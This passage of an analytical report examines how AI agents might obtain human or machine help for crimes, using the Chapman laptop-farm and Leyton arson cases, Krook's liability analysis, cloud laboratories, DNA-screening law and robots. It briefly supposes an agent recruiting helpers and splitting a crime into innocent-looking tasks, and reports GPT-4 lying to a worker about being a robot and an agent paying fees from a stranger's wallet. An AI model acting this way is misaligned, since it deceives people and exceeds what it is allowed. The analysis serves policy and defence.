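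Christina Chapman provided that help from her house in Arizona for about three years. According to WYSU (2025), a public radio station, somebody asked her on LinkedIn in 2020 to be the "U.S. face" of the business. She hosted the laptops, labelled each with the employer and the stolen identity, and passed on the workers' wages through her own bank accounts. Gerut (2025), in *An American who helped North Korean IT workers rake in $17.1 million*, adds that she became so busy she hired two assistants.

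The scheme used 68 stolen identities, defrauded 309 US companies and two international ones, and brought in more than $17 million, according to the IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025), which carries the Justice Department's announcement. In July 2025 a judge sentenced Chapman to 102 months in prison and ordered her to pay $176,850, the amount she had charged in fees, which was about 1% of what the scheme brought in.

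Chapman told the FBI that she had no idea North Korea was involved. This may be true, since a helper can know that a job is illegal without knowing who it is for. But she forged payroll cheques and pleaded guilty to aggravated identity theft, so she can hardly have thought the work was honest.

The people she worked for fared better. The IRS's *Charges and seizures brought in fraud scheme* (2024) identifies three of them only as John Does with aliases, and the State Department offered up to $5 million for information about them. Polish police did arrest Oleksandr Didenko, an alleged middleman whom prosecutors accused of managing as many as 871 false identities. Investigators seized wages owed to more than 19 of the workers.

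A later case ended similarly. In April 2026 the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* announced prison terms of 108 and 92 months for two New Jersey men. Their scheme had placed workers at more than 100 companies and earned North Korea over $5 million. One of them had travelled to China to meet the organisers, including a former classmate he knew to be North Korean. Eight other defendants were still at large.

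US authorities have used indictments and sanctions against some principals. The Justice Department's *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted* reports charges against named individuals. *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings* (Greig, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Treasury sanctioned the alleged leader of a group of workers in Russia and two Russians accused of laundering their earnings. Sanctions can make money harder to move, but they do not bring anyone to trial.

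### A warehouse fire ordered over Telegram

On 20 March 2024 a group of young men set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London, that sent aid and satellite equipment to Ukraine. The judge's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025) attribute the order to the Wagner Group, a Russian military contractor that the UK has banned as a terrorist organisation. Wagner could choose a target from abroad but needed somebody in London to light the fire. The judge said that by hiring locals over the internet, Wagner ensured that "no Russian national was exposed to discovery or capture".

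Dylan Earl, then 20, had joined a Wagner channel on the messaging app Telegram in June 2023 and was soon in contact with two accounts that offered paid "missions". He passed this mission to an online contact, Jake Reeves. The rest of the recruiting was by word of mouth. Reeves asked a friend from college, who asked two other men, one of whom found a driver through his mother.

| Person | Part in the fire | What he knew that night | Outcome |
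|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Earl | Took the job from Wagner | The target and the client | 17 years in custody, 8 of them for a later plot and drug dealing |
| Jake Reeves | Recruited Mensah | That it was arson, but not for whom | 12 years, 3 of them for later agreeing to take Wagner's money |
| Nii Mensah | Recruited Rose and Asmena, filmed the fire | That it was arson, but not for whom | 9 years |
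| Jakeem Rose | Lit the fire | That it was arson, but not for whom | 8 years, plus 10 months for carrying a knife |
| Ugnius Asmena | Found the driver | That it was arson, but not for whom | 7 years |
| The driver | Drove the others there and back | No proven knowledge of a crime | Acquitted |

The fire caused about £1.3 million of damage, but nobody was hurt. Earl told a psychiatrist that he had received €5,000 in cryptocurrency. Reeves expected £8,000 and Mensah £20,000, but whoever ran the Wagner accounts thought the job clumsy and apparently refused to pay in full. There is no evidence that Mensah got anything. Helpers cannot sue a principal they cannot find, but an AI agent that hired through a platform with escrow, as RentAHuman's customers do, could give them more assurance of being paid than Wagner did.

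Reeves kept going after he learned who the client was. He discussed attacks on a restaurant and a wine shop in Mayfair, both owned by a Russian dissident, and tried to bring Mensah back in. The judge accepted that he may have been trying to get money he felt he was owed. Ashton Evans, who had met Earl through drug dealing, also knew about the plans and offered to help. He got six years in custody for failing to report them, and three more for a drugs offence. All of them could have refused. Needing people to carry out a plan is a weaker safeguard than it seems if enough people are willing to go ahead once they know its purpose.

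Police caught Earl three weeks after the fire, in time to prevent the attack on the businesses in Mayfair. He and Reeves became the first people prosecuted under the National Security Act 2023, according to Counter Terrorism Policing's *Men who organised Russia-backed arson at London warehouse jailed*. But the sentencing remarks identify nobody behind the Wagner accounts, and those accounts evidently had other helpers, because ten days after the London fire somebody set fire to a warehouse in Spain that belonged to one of the same companies.

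ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia’s Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), a count by two research institutes, lists 151 incidents across Europe between February 2022 and February 2026, including Leyton. The institutes identified 172 perpetrators, about 95% of whom had no formal link to Russian intelligence. Money was the main motive. About half travelled to the target country for the job, most of them for a few hundred euros. Eleven were under 18, and recruiters often misled young recruits about who the client was. Serving Russian operatives took part in only one case.

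The institutes do not give a total number of arrests, and some of the people they identified got away, including three who damaged a Polish railway line and returned to Belarus. Motives can also be hard to establish. The study classes Earl's group as pro-Kremlin "believers", but the judge found that Earl acted mainly out of greed and that his enthusiasm for Russia may have been role play.

### What the court record leaves out

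Arrests and convictions include only detected cases. Of the 41 incidents ICCT added in its latest update, 29 predated the new monitoring period and came to light late, often because an investigation had only just ended. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, whereas the study attributes 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years. Many of the 320 may have been unrelated to Russia, but nobody can say how many without knowing who was responsible.

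The North Korean cases show a similar gap. Gerut cites UN estimates that the workers earn up to $600 million a year worldwide. Chapman's scheme, the New Jersey scheme and one charged in October 2026 together brought in about $25 million over several years, or around 4% of that annual figure. The UN figure is an upper estimate and includes workers who never used an American host, so investigators could have found a much larger share of the American schemes.

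The people who get caught may also be unrepresentative. Mensah livestreamed the fire and Rose dropped a knife at the scene. More careful helpers are less likely to appear in court, and so are people who never realised they had helped with a crime.

### Krook on crimes that nobody intended

The men in the car at Leyton, apart from the driver, knew they were committing a crime. Krook is more concerned with workers who don't know. Under the *innocent agent* principle, if someone carries out a crime through a helper who lacks the required guilty knowledge, English law treats the helper as a tool and the instigator as the perpetrator. In a sixteenth-century case, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she unknowingly passed part of it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband, but not the wife, of the child's murder.

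A worker who suspects a crime and avoids asking may be guilty through wilful ignorance. Under the Leyton judgment, someone who knowingly commits a crime also cannot escape a heavier sentence by claiming ignorance of its purpose. Defence lawyers argued that the fire had a terrorist connection only for Earl, because the others did not know why Wagner wanted it. The judge disagreed, giving the example of a burglar hired to steal a locked case that turns out to contain vital medicine. The contents make the theft worse even though the burglar did not know about them. She did treat ignorance as mitigation, so the terrorist connection added only moderately to the three younger recruits' sentences. A separate rule on acting for a foreign power requires that the offender knew or should have known they were doing so, and for the arson she applied it only to Earl.

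The innocent agent principle assigns guilt to whoever set the plan in motion. If that is an AI agent, the law cannot convict it. Krook calls this a responsibility gap, a term Andreas Matthias coined in 2004 for cases where machines cause harm that their makers could neither predict nor control.

Krook's introduction describes three scenarios. In the first, a user asks an agent to make lots of money, and the agent hires people to set up an illegal pyramid scheme. In the second, the user is anonymous, so nobody can establish what they wanted. In the third, a team of agents instructs other agents and hires workers, each of whom knows only a fragment of the plan. The body of the paper adds scenarios with a user who deliberately bypasses an agent's safeguards to commit a crime, and with a group of users who have no clear leader.

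For each of the five, he asks whether the user, the agent, the developer and the worker would each be criminally liable. Of the 20 answers, one is a clear yes, for the user who set out to commit the crime. Ten depend on what somebody knew, intended or neglected, and the other nine are no.

This tally makes the gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine are the agent itself, which current law cannot convict in any scenario. Another is the anonymous user, who may well be guilty but can't be found. That problem is old, as the three John Does in Chapman's case show. The new problem is the pyramid scheme, which perhaps nobody intended. A victim could sue for negligence, but Krook expects this to be difficult wherever the agent's conduct was hard to foresee.

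The gap may be wider than he suggests in one respect. He writes that a user who plans one crime with an agent is also responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if the user foresaw that it was possible. That was the rule for human accomplices until 2016, when the UK Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* that foresight is only evidence of intention.

Krook proposes to close the gap mainly with strict liability, under which prosecutors need not prove intent or carelessness. Users would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, much as the keeper of an animal known to be dangerous is liable for the damage it does. They would also commit an offence if they knowingly bypassed an agent's safeguards. Developers would be liable as companies, based on their policies and testing, and strictly liable where their agents endanger society as a whole. He rejects punishing agents themselves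 because a user could start a new copy.

He would also apply strict liability to workers for commonly known risks, and expects courts to develop a duty of care for people who take instructions from agents. This is the least convincing part. Liability makes people more careful, but care helps only if workers can find out what they are dealing with, and the worker who asked GPT-4 whether it was a robot got a false answer. Krook himself warns that police will have a strong incentive to hold a worker responsible if that worker is the only person they can identify. A narrower duty would be fairer. It could cover requests that honest customers rarely make of strangers, such as moving money through a personal account, as Chapman did for years, or lending someone an identity.

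### When the recruiter is an AI agent

Wagner could reach a large audience without AI. One Telegram channel that carried its recruitment messages had more than 500,000 subscribers. Wagner relied on Earl for the slower work of finding people, explaining the job and chasing them up. A capable AI agent could do much of this in many conversations at once, for the price of the computing, and might keep chasing unreliable recruits indefinitely.

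Earl was the link between the Wagner accounts and the men who set the fire, and the British police could reach him. If an AI agent had done his job from abroad, his absence would have been the greatest loss to investigators. The police might have found only people who could not say whom they were working for.

But recruiting on a large scale is risky when the job is plainly criminal, because everyone the agent approaches can report it. Suppose, for illustration, that one stranger in a hundred accepts and one in two hundred goes to the police. An agent that needs one helper must approach about a hundred people, and the chance that none of them reports it is 0.995^100, or about 61%. To find ten helpers it must approach about a thousand, and the chance falls to 0.995^1000, which is less than 1%. Police may not act on a single odd message, but the agent's speed doesn't improve these odds. The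 agent can improve them by splitting the work into tasks that look innocent, as in Krook's worst cases.

An AI agent may also leave better evidence than a human recruiter. Earl deleted messages and told Evans to do the same, and the police never recovered much of what they wrote. If an agent runs on a closed model and hires through a labour platform, the model provider and the platform may both have records of what it did. Krook cites the New York Times's lawsuit against Microsoft as precedent for court orders to preserve chat logs. These records could lead to a user who lives somewhere with an ordinary police force, unlike the organisers in North Korea. The model provider can also cut the agent off at once, whoever the user is.

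This advantage depends on someone looking at the records. OpenAI took three months to discover that its agent had paid fees from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. A closed model may refuse to plan the crime, but Krook cites tests in which eight out of ten chatbots helped supposed attackers in more than half of their responses. If the user runs an open-weight model at home, no provider can refuse the request or keep a log. Investigators then have to start from the platform, the payment and the hired worker, as they did with Chapman.

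### Whom arrest deters

Prosecutors asked for a long sentence for Chapman partly to discourage other Americans, and the judge in London said she wanted to send a signal to "all other potential candidates". Chapman's fees come to about $21,000 for each year of her sentence, and the court ordered her to pay them back, which would already discourage anyone who expected to be caught. Research on deterrence generally finds that the likelihood of getting caught matters more than the length of the sentence, and someone hosting a laptop in a spare room may think that likelihood is small.

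The schemes have continued. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) reports that in September 2026 US authorities raided more than 40 homes in Texas and seized 187 laptops and other devices. Prosecutors accuse two other Americans of hosting laptops from 2019 to 2026, a period that includes Chapman's arrest and sentence. iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* reports that researchers expect the disruption to be short-lived. This doesn't prove that the sentences failed to deter people, because more raids may reflect more investigators, and nobody knows how many people turned down an offer after reading about Chapman.

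The threat of arrest does little to deter people who do not know they are doing anything wrong. Greig summarises an FBI advisory about recruiters who look for Americans under financial stress and pose as Chinese workers or as Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. They ask for mundane favours, such as keeping a laptop online. Someone who believes the story has no reason to expect prison, and a court may lack grounds to convict them.

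The recruiters now also pay Americans to appear on camera, join job interviews, give fingerprints and take drug tests. Some helpers have threatened companies in person. An AI agent could buy the same services, so a check that requires a human body does not necessarily keep out a principal without one. Such a check makes the scheme more expensive and the deception harder to hide from the helper, since few people would think it normal to give fingerprints in a stranger's name. A warning on the job site at that point would probably reach more helpers than news of another helper's conviction.

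## Automated laboratories and the screening of gene orders

Cloud laboratories use automated equipment to run experiments that customers order over the internet. Because customers never touch the equipment, these laboratories are as convenient for an AI agent as for a scientist working from home. Someone recruiting a stranger can say almost anything about what a job is for, but a customer ordering an experiment has less room for invention because the laboratory has to know exactly which materials to mix, in what amounts and for how long.

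### From order to result

Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, runs a cloud laboratory in Boston, which Smith, Wong and colleagues describe in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. An order is a file that specifies the contents of a plastic plate with 384 wells, most of which hold a separate small reaction. Software checks that the laboratory can carry out the order, for example that it has the ingredients and they will fit in the wells. Ginkgo's control software then converts the file into instructions for the machines.

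Each machine sits on its own cart with a robotic arm, and a track carries plates from cart to cart. Dispensers fill the wells, the plate spends about 20 hours in an incubator, and a reader measures the light each well gives off. The customer receives the measurements as a file. However quickly an agent designs a plate, it has to wait for the incubator. At busy times, Ginkgo's plates stayed there for up to 30 hours.

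People make the stock solutions, load them and the clean plates onto the machines, and unload the machines afterwards. As in any laboratory, somebody also has to dispose of waste, clear jams and repair broken instruments. These jobs are small compared with the work the machines do. Each plate had room for four copies each of 78 mixtures, so filling one by hand would have meant pipetting into 312 wells, often with more than ten ingredients apiece.

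### From Coscientist to GPT-5

Programs were choosing laboratory experiments before language models could. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the cycle of a "self-driving" laboratory. A program represents what is known so far, selects an experiment, turns it into a procedure for the machines, then uses the results to choose the next one. Many of these programs use Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that estimates from past results which untested option is most worth trying. They can be very good at choosing experiments, but each works only on the kind of problem its makers set up.

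Coscientist, which Daniil Boiko and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published in 2023, was more flexible. *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science* (2026) describes it as a framework in which agents based on GPT-4 organised chemical experiments. Coscientist looked up reactions on the web, read the equipment's manuals and wrote the code to control a liquid-handling robot. The reactions were already well known, and people still moved the plates between instruments. The advance was that a user could have a reaction run by requesting it in ordinary English.

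OpenAI and Ginkgo then gave a newer model, GPT-5, a problem that nobody had fully solved. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) announced the result on 5 February. Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins with the contents of broken-open cells instead of living ones. It is useful for making small amounts quickly, but it is expensive. GPT-5 had to find the mixture of ingredients that produced a standard test protein at the lowest cost per gram. The protein glows, so the machines could measure the yield from the brightness of each well.

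GPT-5 designed six rounds of experiments over six months. It had no example reactions to work from in the first round, but in later rounds it had the results of the previous rounds.

| Round | Plates | Mixtures tested | What people changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | 7,502 | Adjusted the stock solutions so that the machines dispensed them more precisely |
| 2 | 32 | 1,656 | No major change reported |
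| 3 | 64 | 3,586 | Bought some of the ingredients GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | 3,211 | Improved the DNA and cell extract; gave GPT-5 a computer, internet access, more data and a paper on the previous record |
| 5 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change reported |
| 6 | 128 | 7,809 | Wrote a scoring guide for choosing among GPT-5's designs |

Smith and colleagues report that the six rounds used 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures in total, but their figures for the separate rounds add up to 28,008 mixtures. The whole project, including other tests, used more than 580 plates and 36,000 mixtures.

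The best mixture produced the protein at $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record of $698, which another team reported in 2025. It also yielded 27% more protein per litre. GPT-5 clearly contributed. Before it had access to the other team's paper, it suggested several of the ingredients that made the earlier record possible. It also pointed out that a cheap chemical for keeping acidity steady had an outsized effect on cost.

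People contributed more to the saving than the phrase "autonomous lab" suggests. The cell extract and the DNA encoding the protein made up more than 90% of the cost of the previous record. Ginkgo's standard set-up used less of both, and GPT-5 apparently did not choose those amounts. At the earlier yield, the smaller amounts alone would have lowered the cost to about $560 per gram, achieving half of the saving. But GPT-5's mixtures may have kept the yield up with less extract, so this doesn't mean that people deserve exactly half of the credit.

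Credit for the big improvement in the fourth round is equally hard to divide between Ginkgo's staff, who had just redesigned the DNA and improved the extract, and GPT-5, which had just received new tools and the other team's paper. Smith and colleagues' main text reports no comparison with an older optimisation program on the same problem. Such a program might have found a similar mixture, though it could not have requested new ingredients and explained the request.

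The $422 figure comes from reactions in small tubes, which staff tested by hand. The previous record used the same format. On the automated plates, the same mixture yielded only slightly more than the earlier team's mixture had. Other mixtures that GPT-5 designed did much better on the plates, so the improvement was not limited to the tubes.

Smith and colleagues write that human intervention was "largely limited" to preparing, loading and unloading materials. This fairly describes a normal day in the laboratory, but it leaves out much of the work that made such days possible. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the procedures the machines followed and tested by hand how well the machines dispensed different liquids. Of the paper's 52 authors, 46 list Ginkgo as their employer and six list OpenAI.

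Only two of GPT-5's 480 plates had serious design flaws. One design would have overfilled the wells, and the other contained nothing but two sugars because of a unit conversion error. The error rate was low partly because checking software rejected many designs before they reached a machine. For each round, GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as the laboratory needed.

Agents now need less of this preparation. GPT-5 was deliberately kept from writing the machines' procedures, and current models are much stronger than GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. The shared equipment specification that Anthropic previewed in August 2026 should also speed up connecting an agent to new instruments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, also from August 2026, finds that self-driving laboratories increasingly use agents to operate their software and read their documentation. It warns that a wrong command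 in a laboratory can break equipment or hurt someone, which makes it more serious than a false sentence in a chat.

Agents still struggle to perceive what is happening on the bench. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (2025) identifies this as a critical weakness of automated laboratories and presents a system that adjusts its procedures to the state of its instruments. Its designers want people without laboratory training to be able to use it. General-purpose robots could eventually take over the loading as well, but until they do, a laboratory will still need a technician, even if only for an hour a day.

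Ginkgo was OpenAI's partner and knew the purpose of the work, so the project did not test whether a cloud laboratory would notice a harmful order. Because people had already chosen the protein, the software only had to check that the machines could make each mixture, not whether it should be made.

### What a DNA supplier can check

Even an automated laboratory has to buy materials. Ginkgo's staff built the DNA for GPT-5's experiments and then paid another company, Genewiz, to produce it in bulk. A customer who wants a new piece of DNA usually sends its sequence to a synthesis company as a string of letters, each standing for a chemical unit called a nucleotide. The company builds the molecule and ships it.

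The company turns a digital design into a physical thing, and it can refuse to do so. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, call synthetic DNA and its chemical relatives an outstanding chokepoint for governing biotechnology. They have a stake in this view because they work for Sentinel Bio, an organisation that promotes screening, but synthetic DNA fits the definition of a chokepoint better than most of what agents depend on in other fields.

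Suppliers that screen their orders check both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with lists of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA associated with dangerous pathogens or toxins. People who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests may need these sequences too, so the supplier also checks whether the customer is who they claim to be and has a legitimate use for the order. It can then ship the order, ask for more information, refuse, or report the customer to the authorities.

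Unlike hired workers and cloud computing companies, a DNA supplier can examine exactly what it is being asked to make, and nothing an agent writes in an email will change the sequence. An agent can still lie about the purpose, so the customer check matters too. To pass it, the agent would need a person or institution with a credible reason for the order to vouch for it, just as Luna needed a company to sign the lease.

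Suppliers began screening gene orders without any legal duty to do so. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists first built a virus chemically and showed that the technology could be misused. Private organisations developed screening software in the mid-2000s, and suppliers formed consortia to share standards. The US government first issued guidance, also voluntary, in 2010.

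The best-known of these groups is the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen both sequences and customers. The consortium has long estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. *Sequence Screening*, the policy page of the American supplier Blue Heron Bio, links to the consortium and describes the company's guidelines as compliant with Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the voluntary policy stayed in place, which probably did no harm.

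Large companies dominate the consortium's figure, and screening appears much less common when every supplier counts equally. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without advertising it. Zakaria and colleagues point out that many suppliers in poorer countries don't screen because no government has raised the subject with them, not because they object. Some of these suppliers should therefore be fairly easy to persuade.

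### What the law requires

**United States.** In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal funding for the life sciences. Researchers with federal money could buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that met certain standards. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* says the first stage was planned for April 2025 and a stricter second stage for October 2026.

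On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The new policy appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's analysis *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers to federally funded researchers will have to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

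The new policy's main change is that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will set the standards and test both the screening systems and the suppliers. The 2024 framework largely relied on suppliers to declare their own compliance. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* adds that the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers. Researchers who buy elsewhere could lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

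None of these purchasing rules applies yet. They take effect gradually and reach full force in October 2027, so in early December 2026 screening by American suppliers is still mostly voluntary. The policy also binds only people who take federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The May 2025 order was supposed to extend screening to that research, but NTI finds only a statement of hope in the new policy, with nothing to enforce it.

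The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in January as S. 3741, would apply to any company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to anyone in the United States.

| | 2024 framework | Policy of November 2026 | Senate bill S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose purchases it covers | Federally funded researchers' | Federally funded researchers' | Everyone's in the United States |
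| Who checks suppliers | Mostly the suppliers themselves | NIST | Auditors and testers, under rules from the Commerce Department |
| Main penalty | Loss of funding for the buyer | Loss of funding for the buyer, for up to five years | Damages of up to $750,000 for the supplier |
| Status in December 2026 | Replaced | Full force in October 2027 | Not passed |

The bill would also set up a system for suppliers to compare suspicious orders without exposing their customers' data, making it harder for a buyer to evade checks by using several suppliers. To limit the burden on honest buyers, it would allow faster reviews for established institutions and exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks.

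Some of the companies the bill would regulate support it. Senator Cotton's office lists the DNA manufacturers Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies among the bill's backers, along with Ginkgo. They have a commercial reason to support it, because a company that pays for screening has to compete with companies that don't. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, count this support as a source of political momentum but also warn of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Large suppliers could afford to meet complicated requirements that would drive smaller suppliers out of the market.

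The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI also want screening to be required by law, and signed an open letter supporting this in June 2026, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Screening would shift some of the responsibility for preventing misuse away from these companies. But it would still work when a model's safeguards fail or when somebody uses an open-weight model that has none, so the companies' interest largely matches the public's.

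Congress has moved slowly. A related House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and is still in committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026). The House passed a weaker bill, H.R. 3029, in July, according to the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. In *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, the committee summarises that bill as support for voluntary standards "without regulation". Bills not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and NTI is already asking the next Congress to combine S. 3741 and H.R. 10197.

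**United Kingdom.** In October 2024, the government published guidance asking suppliers to screen sequences and customers. Following it is voluntary, and no general legal duty to screen appears to have replaced it. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a UK-focused analysis that estimates the security benefit of screening at about £3.50 for every £1 spent. The costs are fairly easy to estimate, but the benefits depend on how likely a rare catastrophe is and how often screening would prevent it, so the ratio could be far too high or far too low.

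**European Union.** The European Commission has proposed mandatory screening as part of a wider law on biotechnology. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, lists the proposal among signs of international progress. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on the text before it becomes law. Until then, there appears to be no EU-wide duty to screen.

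### Where screening falls short

Suppliers outside any scheme are the most obvious weakness. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If the industry only just met both goals, and 90% of the companies that screen did so effectively, a dangerous order sent to a random company would face an effective check about 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9).

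That is lower than the 90% refusal rate of the imaginary couriers, but a refusal by a DNA supplier can have worse consequences for the customer. A courier who turns down a parcel usually tells nobody, whereas the new American policy will send flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. Each attempt therefore adds to the risk of an investigation, as it does for an agent recruiting strangers for an obvious crime. Because each attempt carries this risk, Monrad and colleagues want policies and public statements to leave outsiders unsure which suppliers might let an order through.

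Mehta and Hopkins argue that American rules could also affect suppliers abroad, which may adopt screening to keep their access to the US market. The rules would have less influence on companies that serve only local customers.

Benchtop machines let a laboratory make DNA without ordering it from anyone. The November policy requires new machines sold to federally funded buyers to run only jobs authorised by a verified screening system, with limited exceptions for offline use. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports, citing an article in *Science*, that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is worried about the many machines already in use, which the policy does not cover. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these machines back or offer trade-ins but doesn't oblige them to. This gap should narrow as old machines wear out, though that could take many years.

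Screening also depends on comparison with known dangers, so a sequence that is truly new is difficult for anyone to judge.

The American system may have trouble starting on time as well. NIST has less than a year to write standards, build its tests and verify screening systems, and its duties under the policy depend on available funding. Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that the funding was uncertain, but he called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Because this is executive policy, a later president could also weaken it without asking Congress.

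Gronvall regards screening as one measure among several and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural pandemic. Screening is still unusually cheap for the protection it provides. Most customers work at established institutions and order harmless sequences, so a good system should add little cost or delay for them.

### The customers of cloud laboratories

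Cloud laboratories do not appear to face comparable checks. S. 3741 covers companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it. A cloud laboratory that sold DNA would be covered, but the bill does not mention running experiments for others. Neither NTI nor CITI Program describes the November policy as requiring checks on such work.

Operators need contracts and payment, so they generally know which company or university an account belongs to. Some may also examine their customers' plans carefully, but there seems to be no public standard for this, and no outside party tests whether they do it. Knowing the account holder is also less informative when an agent designs the experiments, since the person who signed the contract may not have read the plans.

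An operator could see more than a DNA supplier if it looked, because it receives the whole experiment and the results, often over many rounds, while a supplier sees one order. No human reviewer would read 29,527 mixtures of ingredients one at a time, but an operator could approve a project's purpose and list of materials at the start, then have software flag any order that goes beyond them. Ginkgo's checking software already enforced a list of permitted ingredients for GPT-5. When GPT-5 proposed an ingredient that wasn't on the list, a person had to decide whether to buy it.

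## Robots under the direction of language models

The machines in a cloud laboratory can work alone for hours because everything they handle arrives on a standard plate. Most errands that agents hire people for take place in shops, streets and homes, which are not arranged for machines. With a robot that could work in such places, an agent would not have to rely on people who might refuse to help it. Robots are improving very quickly, but in late 2026 they are still too slow, unreliable and expensive to replace most of the people agents hire.

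### A planner and a controller

Robots that take instructions in ordinary language usually run on two layers of software. A language model examines the scene and chooses the next step, such as picking up a rag. A faster program, the controller, turns that step into limb movements. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, traces the idea to SayCan, which Google researchers released in April 2022. SayCan's language model could break down cleaning up a spill into getting a rag and going to the spill, but it needed other software to move the robot.

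A robot's controller has to be fast. *Helix*, Figure's description of the software in its humanoid robots, gives a rate of 200 commands a second. A cup that slips off a table hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds, enough time for about 80 commands. GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, pauses for seconds at a time to compute its next movement, so the cup would hit the floor before the robot reacted.

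Language models also learn little about touch from text. People often write that cups belong in the cupboard, but rarely how hard to grip one. Google's researchers addressed this in 2023 with RT-2, a language model they trained further on 130,000 robot demonstrations so that it produced gripper positions instead of words. Many controllers now work this way. The largest version of RT-2 needed four AI chips outside the robot and issued only one to three commands a second.

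In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether Astra could control a robot without a trained controller. Astra chose each position for the robot's grippers, and simple software worked out the joint movements. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 simulated attempts at 42 tasks. All 40 robot-specific controllers on the benchmark's public ranking scored lower, the best at 19.3%, though they were good at very different things from Astra. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, succeeded 0.9% of the time.

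| Simulated task | GPT-6 Astra | Best controller on that task |
|---|---|---|
| Arrange digits into the largest number | 60% | 4.7% |
| Solve an equation | 40% | 0% |
| Stack blocks as described in words | 40% | 2.7% |
| Play tic-tac-toe | 0% | 58.7% |
| Insert tubes into a rack | 0% | 59.3% |
| Build a tower | 2% | 78.7% |

Astra failed the tic-tac-toe task in all 50 attempts, although it can surely state the rules of the game. In one attempt at building a tower, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one. Zhang and colleagues suspect that Astra reasons poorly about contact, force and collisions, although poor perception or the limits of the interface could also explain the failures. The comparison slightly favours Astra, because it received a written description of each task and the controllers did not.

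Tests on real hardware show the same gap. 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only two of 20. When it tried to control a walking four-legged robot directly, at 50 commands a second, it lasted five seconds. *VICTR* (2026), which describes a robot-specific system and a small trial of Astra in its place, also found that Astra planned well but was limited by physical execution.

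A separate controller doesn't always help, at least when the task tests memory more than touch. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) gave Astra 16 kinds of task that depend on remembering earlier events. Astra succeeded in 92.1% of 800 attempts when it commanded every gripper movement itself, but its success rate was 79.1% when it directed a controller trained for those tasks. Future models may not need a separate controller if they become fast enough.

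### Two experiments from 2025

In August 2025 Anthropic randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics specialists, into two teams of four and asked each team to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

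Claude helped most with connecting a laptop to the robot dog's camera and lidar, a sensor that maps the surroundings with laser light. The team without Claude believed wrong advice they found online, gave up on the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. Neither team got its dog to fetch the ball by itself. The experiment involved only two teams and lasted one day, so it is weak evidence of exactly how much Claude helped.

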